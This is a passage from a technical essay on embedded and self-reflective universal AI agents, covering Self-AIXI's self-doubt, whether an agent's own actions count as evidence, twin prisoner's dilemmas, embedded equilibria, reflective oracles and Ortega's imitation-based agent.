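The result also depends on whether the agent updates β on the action it is considering. Suppose one policy jumps with probability 0.9 and then swims, and another jumps with probability 0.1 and then sinks. If the first has weight 0.3, an agent that doesn't update expects 0.3 from jumping and stays. An agent that does update treats the jump as evidence that it is a swimmer, expects about 0.79, and jumps. Catt and colleagues' paper is inconsistent on this point, and Wyeth and colleagues note that without the update Self-AIXI would be a kind of causal decision theorist. If the first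 policy has weight 0.05, jumping is worth only 0.32 even with the update. The agent then stays, and because the first policy usually jumps, its weight falls to about 0.006.

Planning two steps ahead would solve this version, since the agent would then choose both the jump and the swim. But if the crossing took a third action, the agent could doubt that it would take it. Meulemans and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of planned steps k, there are a computable environment and a universal mixture for which this kind of doubt keeps the agent from ever converging to the optimal planner, even though it has a grain of truth. Their proof adapts the dogmatic prior to the agent's beliefs about itself, using a universal computer that makes the agent nearly certain that it always goes "up", and that it would go back to "up" even after k moves "down" in a row.

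The theorem covers Self-AIXI, the case k = 1, so it disproves the conjecture about the off-policy condition. Meulemans and colleagues credit Wyeth with pointing out the failure, though without a rigorous proof. They also prove that the agents' behaviour approaches a best response to their own beliefs if the number of planned steps grows without limit and the calculation errors shrink to 0.

However, an agent that plans more steps assumes control over more of its own actions. In the radioactive room, an agent that plans just two steps ahead repeats AIXI's mistake, since it again plans to enter and pull, and expects 1. The agent that plans one step ahead doubts itself in both cases, which is correct in that room but a mistake on the island. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

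### The broken self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with one that is easier to interpret. For deterministic environments, his theorem stated that for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if self-reflective AIXI gives weight at least 1 − δ to the true account of itself and its environment, its value is within ε of the best possible. To do nearly as well as possible, an agent would then only need to be fairly sure of what kind of agent it is.

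The idea behind the proof is that an agent chooses the best overall plan if it always picks the best next action and correctly expects to keep doing so. Wyeth expanded each action's value into alternating averages over percepts and maximums over next actions, until the result looked like AIXI's formula with a small error.

He later added a note to the post marking the theorem as "currently broken". The expansion treats the agent's estimates as accurate after every action, but they can be too low after an action the agent doesn't take.

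Suppose the agent on the island gives weight 0.99 to "I stay" and 0.01 to "I jump and sink". Only the second hypothesis gives a jump any probability, so when the agent conditions on jumping, only that hypothesis remains and jumping has value 0. The agent therefore stays, which makes the first hypothesis true, and gets 0.5 when it could have got 1. The result would be the same if the second hypothesis had a weight of one in a billion. A universal mixture also contains hypotheses in which the agent jumps and swims, but an unfortunate choice of universal computer can make their weight negligible.

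This agent correctly predicts its own actions with near certainty, but to value jumping correctly, it would also have to be right about what it would do in the water. If its model of itself were its actual policy, with an action for every history, jumping would be worth 1 and it would jump. A high weight on the true history can't ensure that the agent is right about what it would do in the water, because that history contains no jump.

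Wyeth writes that cooperative oracles (reflective oracles chosen to favour good joint outcomes) might allow a repair, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. His note was still on the post in May 2026, and none of his LessWrong post titles up to mid-August 2026 mentions a repair.

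## Whether an agent's own action is evidence (2025–2026)

When the agent on the island conditioned on jumping, only the hypothesis in which it sinks remained. If the jump had not counted as evidence, "I stay" would have kept its weight of 0.99, but the agent would then have had to use that hypothesis to predict the result of a jump it rules out. Two universal theories that appeared four months apart differ on whether the agent's own actions count as evidence. Both use one mixture over models that generate whole histories, including actions. Meulemans and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, let the agent's actions change the models' weights, while Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, lets only observations change them.

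### Counting the action

The universes of Meulemans and colleagues are joint models λ, and the mixture ρ is their weighted sum. The weights change once when the agent takes an action a, and again when the percept e arrives:

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | hae) = w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha) / ρ(e | ha)

The agent predicts its next action with the weights from before the action, and the percept with the weights from after it:

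ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

ρ(e | ha) = Σ w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha)

The first of these predictions is the agent's self-model, and the second is its environment model. Joint AIXI uses the same equations, so it also expects 0.9 from a pull when the universes are A (the lever is live and the agent usually pulls it) and B (the lever is dead and the agent rarely pulls it).

To choose its actions, the agent keeps the environment model and replaces the self-model with a policy π:

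ρ^π(a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = π(a₁) · ρ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ρ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The embedded best response is the policy with the highest value under ρ^π after every history. This is the action-evidential rule of 2015. Meulemans and colleagues prefer it to the causal rule because it lets similar agents cooperate, and because current sequence-prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

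They also describe the agent's choice without separating the environment from the universe. Suppose every universe on the list is deterministic. Conditioning on an action then removes all universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent takes the action whose remaining universes give the highest expected reward. It acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. The percepts then remove the universes that don't match them.

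A policy π may take an action to which the mixture gives probability 0. The grain of uncertainty rules this out by requiring the mixture to give every history and action positive probability. The mixture meets this requirement if it includes at least one universe that behaves uniformly at random.

Such a universe can by itself determine the value of an action. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to a universe in which it always leaves the lever and gets 0.6, and 0.01 to a universe that picks each action and each reward (0, 0.6 or 1) at random. After ten steps of leaving the lever, the random universe's weight has fallen by a factor of 6 at each step, to about 1.7 · 10⁻¹⁰. But it is the only universe in which a pull can happen, so the agent values a pull at (0 + 0.6 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.53. The condition guarantees that the agent has an expectation for a pull, but not that this expectation reflects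 how the lever behaves.

### Why universes don't split into policies and environments

A universe λ that gives every action a positive probability can be split into a policy λ(a | h) and an environment λ(e | ha). Meulemans and colleagues point out that if we split every universe this way, mix the environments and let only the percepts change their weights, we generally get a different model from ρ. For example, universes A and B have the environments "live" and "dead", with weight 1/2 each. The mixture of environments expects 0.5 from a pull, while ρ expects 0.9.

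We can also reproduce all of the embedded agent's choices by giving AIXI a list with just one environment, ρ(e | ha) itself. This AIXI is certain about its environment, while the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it lives in. The difference matters if the agents explore by Thompson sampling. The embedded agent would draw universe A half the time and universe B half the time, but this AIXI has only one environment to draw.

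To measure how far a universe is from splitting cleanly, Meulemans and colleagues define its degree of functional similarity:

S(λ) = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

Here π and ν are the policy and environment in λ, w(π) is the total weight of all universes that contain π, and w(ν) is the total weight of all universes that contain ν. For universe A, S is log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. If S is 0 for every universe, policy and environment are independent, and the embedded agent behaves exactly like one that updates on percepts alone.

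The total prediction error in universe λ is at most −log₂ w(λ) bits, which is 1 bit for universe A. With the same policies and environments but independent weights, the bound would be 2 bits, so the difference between the bounds is S. These are only upper bounds, and both agents can make identical predictions even when S is large. But on average over the universes, weighted by its own weights, the agent that keeps the connection never predicts worse than the other.

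That average is reliable only if the agent's weights describe the connection correctly. If the lever is live and the agent rarely pulls it, the true universe is neither A nor B, and an agent that considers only those two can never learn the truth. The independent weights would have given this universe a weight of 1/4.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Agents are often connected in this way. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, organisms share genes, and agents that face similar tasks may arrive at similar methods. Meulemans and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy as their main example.

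In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. These are the payoffs from the earlier game between two copies of reflective AIXI, multiplied by 5. If the agent believes that the twin will match its action with probability q, whichever action it takes, then cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has an expected payoff of q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

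| Probability q of a match | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7, so the twin doesn't have to be an exact copy. An agent that treats its own action as an intervention always defects, as the copies of reflective AIXI did.

In every universe on the agent's list, the two players choose independently, given the history so far. The agent's choice therefore doesn't cause the twin's. It is evidence about the twin's choice only because cooperating raises the weight the agent gives to universes in which both players tend to cooperate.

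An agent can also learn that its opponent is a copy. In an example by Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents play many rounds and care only about the current one. Each gives prior probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over policies. The payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. If the other is a copy, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting. If it isn't, cooperating earns 1 less, whatever the other does. So the agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

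The agents run the same program and therefore always make the same move, which would be a coincidence if they were unrelated. Let mₖ be the prior probability that a random policy defects for k rounds against an opponent that also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ)

Suppose α = 0.1 and mₖ = 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. The probability is 0.40 after three rounds and 0.504 after four, so the agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.04, the probability never rises above 0.46, so they defect forever. Two pairs of agents with different priors could therefore observe the same four rounds and then settle on different behaviour.

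Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. A universal mixture gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so it always connects the agent's policy with its environment to some degree.

But an agent that updates only on percepts can also reach cooperation. The same paper gives such an agent an environment in which the other player's move is a copy of its own. If this environment has prior weight α, the agent starts to cooperate under the same condition. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's, but all its predictions come true. The paper considers a large weight harder to justify for the copying environment than for identical agents. I find this argument weak, since a program that copies an action is very short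 and a universal mixture should give it substantial weight too.

### What an equilibrium assumes about untaken actions

Once both twins are certain to cooperate, their models give defection probability 0, so the conditional probability that made them cooperate becomes 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues define it with a conditional completion. They take a sequence of models that approach the final model, each with a grain of uncertainty, and use the limit of their conditional probabilities as the missing value.

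The result depends on the sequence of models. Suppose each model gives mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε, with ε shrinking to 0. If nearly all of ε goes to mutual defection, then in the limit the twin defects whenever the agent does, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3. If nearly all of ε goes to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 5. Both sequences approach the same model, in which the twins always cooperate, and no number of cooperative rounds can distinguish the two sequences.

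The paper uses completions to define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own completed model, and each model gives the correct probability to every history the agents produce. Mutual cooperation between twins is such an equilibrium with the first completion but not with the second. In repeated games where the agents know their payoffs and see each other's moves, embedded agents with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

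An embedded equilibrium fixes the missing conditionals for everyone. It adds a probability distribution d over a set of permitted universes, which all agents know. For actions that an agent takes with positive probability, the conditionals come from the true universe ν. For all others they come from d. Formally, they are the limit of the conditionals of

(1 − ε) · ν + ε · d

as ε goes to 0. An agent that considers an action it never takes thus concludes that it must be in a different universe, and uses d to work out which.

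The distribution d could reflect natural facts, such as kinship, or a rule set by a designer, such as training agents against copies of themselves. If d contains only universes in which the twins match, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If d leaves the other players' policies unchanged whatever the agent does, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. d is an input to the theory, like the graph in functional decision theory. When all players use the same mixture, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium, but the shared mixture then determines what d contains.

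Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium does. When the agents also have to learn their rewards, the subjective concept rules out almost no behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some choice of models and completions makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent only needs to believe that any deviation leads to hell, as under the dogmatic prior. The result also holds for agents that update only on percepts.

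For embedded agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, the paper adapts the "sensibly off-policy" condition of Catt and colleagues. An agent's shortfall is the gap between the best achievable value and the value it expects to get, both computed under ρ. The condition limits how much larger this shortfall may be after an untaken action than after the actions the agent takes. It therefore concerns how far the agent trusts itself to act well after an untaken action, and it doesn't require ρ to be right about the world.

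On the island, the agent violates the condition when it believes that it might choose to sink. If it instead wrongly believes that the water kills anyone who enters, even those who swim, then it expects a value of 0 after a jump and believes that 0 is the best it could achieve. The condition therefore holds, and the agent stays on the island forever.

### The reflective universal inductor

Convergence requires the agent's prior to include the true universe, which is harder to arrange than including the true environment. AIXI's true environment does not depend on its prior, but the true universe contains the agent's own policy, which depends on both its prior and how it plans. Changing the prior therefore changes the universe it has to include.

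Meulemans and colleagues therefore want a list that contains all computable universes and the universes that result when agents using this list act in a computable world. They get one such list from reflective oracles and another from a new device, the reflective universal inductor. Its oracle answers questions of the form "is ρ(b | x) greater than p?", where x is a string of bits, b is a possible next bit, and ρ is a universal mixture over machines that can query this same oracle.

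The machines write actions and percepts alternately on a single output tape, as strings of bits. For each bit, a machine first calculates a number N without the oracle, then computes with at most N questions to the oracle, and then writes the bit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an oracle with consistent answers exists even though ρ and the machines depend on each other.

If a machine may run forever without writing its next bit, a reflective oracle can divide the missing probability between the possible outputs in any way. The reflective universal inductor, like Solomonoff's, leaves this probability out of its mixture. If the true universe always writes its next bit, including the missing probability makes no difference in the limit on the histories the agent produces. After an action the agent never takes, no observation corrects the arbitrary division, so leaving it out removes one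 source of arbitrary expectations, though the choice of prior remains another.

The device has two drawbacks. All agents that use the same oracle must share its prior, while agents with a reflective oracle may each have their own. The limit on questions also means that these agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead and must rely on their self-model after that.

### Counting only observations

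Ortega starts with a similar mixture over programs that generate complete histories, but treats the agent's actions as interventions. If the agent takes action a after history h and then observes o, the weight of program p becomes

w(p | hao) = w(p | h) · p(o | h, a) / Σ w(p′ | h) · p′(o | h, a)

with the sum over all programs p′. The action alone leaves the weights unchanged, and the probabilities that the programs gave to past actions never enter. Wyeth and Hutter had suggested the same weights when they proposed averaging the extracted environments.

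Ortega avoids the ratios of probabilities that their version needs by defining each program through one-step rules, which give a probability for the next symbol after any string, including strings the program would never produce. Such a program predicts what follows a pull even if it gives pulling probability 0, so the theory needs no grain of uncertainty. However, the list of programs is smaller, because some lower semicomputable semimeasures have no lower semicomputable one-step rules.

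His argument against counting actions as evidence uses two programs that agree on how the world responds to every action but disagree on which actions the agent takes. The world's responses can't distinguish them. If actions counted as evidence, the agent would still shift weight towards whichever program better predicted its own choices, although it had learned nothing about the world.

Other agents' actions count as evidence because the agent receives them as observations. Seeing a person reach for the lever can be evidence that the lever is live, but the agent's own reach for it is not.

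### An agent that samples its actions

Ortega's agent doesn't maximise reward. It draws its next action from the mixture:

π(a | h) = Σ w(p | h) · p(a | h)

The agent can get the same effect by drawing one program according to the current weights and then taking an action with the probabilities that program gives. The method comes from the Bayesian control rule, which Ortega and Daniel Braun published in 2010. That rule already used a mixture over joint models and excluded the agent's actions from the evidence. Its users usually paired each environment with the best policy for it, so learning about the environment also determined how to act. With this pairing, the rule works like Thompson sampling.

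The choice of update rule is especially important when the agent samples its actions. Suppose the lever is live and the agent samples from universes A and B, starting with weight 1/2 each. With observation-only updates, it pulls with probability 0.5 at every step until its first pull reveals that the lever is live, so the probability of ten steps without a pull is 1/1024. If it counts its own actions as evidence, each step without a pull makes it more confident that it is in universe B, and so less likely to pull. The probability of ten steps without a pull is then ½ · 0.9¹⁰ + ½ · 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.17. After those ten steps, the agent is almost certain that the lever is dead, purely because of its own random choices.

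After a pull that gives a reward of 1, only universe A remains possible, but the agent still pulls just nine times in ten because the agent in universe A does. Its average reward is therefore 0.96 instead of 1. It reproduces the behaviour its programs describe, including the mistakes.

### A bound on imitation errors

Ortega judges an action by comparing it with what the world would have produced in its place. Suppose there is a stream of questions, each followed by its answer. Before each answer, a coin flip determines whether the world or the agent supplies it. The agent predicts the answer without knowing the result of the flip. If the world answers, the agent learns from the answer as an observation. If the agent answers, it samples from the same prediction and doesn't see the answer the world would have given.

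Let D be the agent's error on one of its own answers, measured as the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) over the world's possible answers x. Here μ is the true process and M is the agent's mixture. If the agent answers with probability b at each slot, the expected sum of its errors over an infinite stream is at most

b/(1 − b) · ln(1/w(μ))

The proof takes two steps.

1. The world's answers are part of the stream that the mixture predicts. Because M dominates μ, the expected errors on these answers add up to at most ln(1/w(μ)).
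2. The size of the error at a slot is fixed before the coin lands. The coin gives the slot to the agent with probability b and to the world with probability 1 − b, so the expected error on the agent's answers is b/(1 − b) times the expected error on the world's.

If μ has weight 1/1024 and the coin is fair, the bound is about 6.9. If every question has one right answer, the same bound applies to the expected number of wrong answers. If the agent has to answer nine questions in ten, the bound is about 62. Ortega uses the theorem to show that there is a stream from which the agent learns to imitate any computable function, including on questions that first appear late in the stream.

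The theorem requires the coin to be random and hidden from the agent. It fails if the agent can tell when it will have to answer, because two programs can then agree on every answer the world supplies and still differ on what to write when the agent is asked. It also fails if the world supplies answers only to easy questions, because those answers are not representative of the answers to harder ones.

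Ortega uses the term "counterfactual action" for the answer that the world would have given. This answer specifies what the agent should do, but not what would follow from an action that nobody takes. If a demonstrator always leaves a live lever alone, an agent that learns to do the same makes no errors by this measure and never finds out what a pull would give. Ortega notes that programs can match every observed outcome and still make different predictions elsewhere, and that only actions for which their predictions differ can distinguish them. He does not claim that the agent earns the most reward or behaves safely.

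### What each rule throws away

An agent's action can be evidence about its own hardware. In the radioactive room from the previous section, an agent that counts its actions learns how often the radiation makes it press the wrong button. But under Ortega's rule, a program that predicts the button presses gains no advantage over one that predicts only pulls, however many presses the history contains. So the agent keeps its initial expectations about its own behaviour unless an observation also reports the presses.

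An agent's own action can also be evidence about other agents, even after the decision is over. Suppose the agent has already cooperated and now has to guess what another agent did in a separate room. It gives probability 1/2 to the other being an exact copy that makes the same choice, and otherwise expects cooperation half the time. If it counts its own action as evidence, it expects cooperation with probability 0.75. Under the observation-only rule, the probability is 0.5 whether the agent cooperated or defected. The dispute over Newcomb's problem doesn't arise here because the agent has nothing left to choose, and the observation-only prediction is worse. The evidence is weaker if the copies sample their actions separately, as Ortega's agents do.

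Counting every action as evidence has the opposite problem. An agent's choice to leave the lever because 0.5 is less than 0.6 is no evidence about the lever. But if the agent counts that choice, it gives more weight to models that happened to connect leaving with a dead lever. If its prior contains a grain of truth, its predictions about the actions it takes still converge, but its expectation for a pull can stay wrong.

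Whether an action is evidence therefore depends on what produced it. A twitch is evidence about the arm, while the result of a calculation is evidence about anything else that runs the same calculation, but usually not about the lever. Both rules treat all of the agent's actions alike, whatever produced them.

### Where the boundary remains

Neither theory removes the Cartesian boundary. In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, one program writes the whole history, including the agent's actions, so the computation that produces the actions is part of the universe. But a fixed code determines which bits on the tape are actions. The embedded best response also replaces the self-model with a freely chosen policy at every future step, so the environment model again receives actions as inputs. An agent that plans this way therefore makes AIXI's mistake in the radioactive room, while the version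 that plans one step ahead can develop the same groundless self-doubt as the agent on the island.

Ortega puts the boundary between actions and observations in the interface. His programs generate a single stream of symbols without distinguishing the two. A separate rule, the gate, determines who writes the next symbol, and the agent does not count the symbols it wrote as evidence. The one-step rules also accept any action, whether or not the program would have produced it, as AIXI's environment programs do.

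The agent must therefore be certain which symbols are its own. If radiation changes an action before the agent's memory records it, the agent treats the altered action as its own choice. A physical agent would have to learn where its control ends. Neither theory, however, contains hypotheses about whether a twitch of the agent's arm is an action or a percept.
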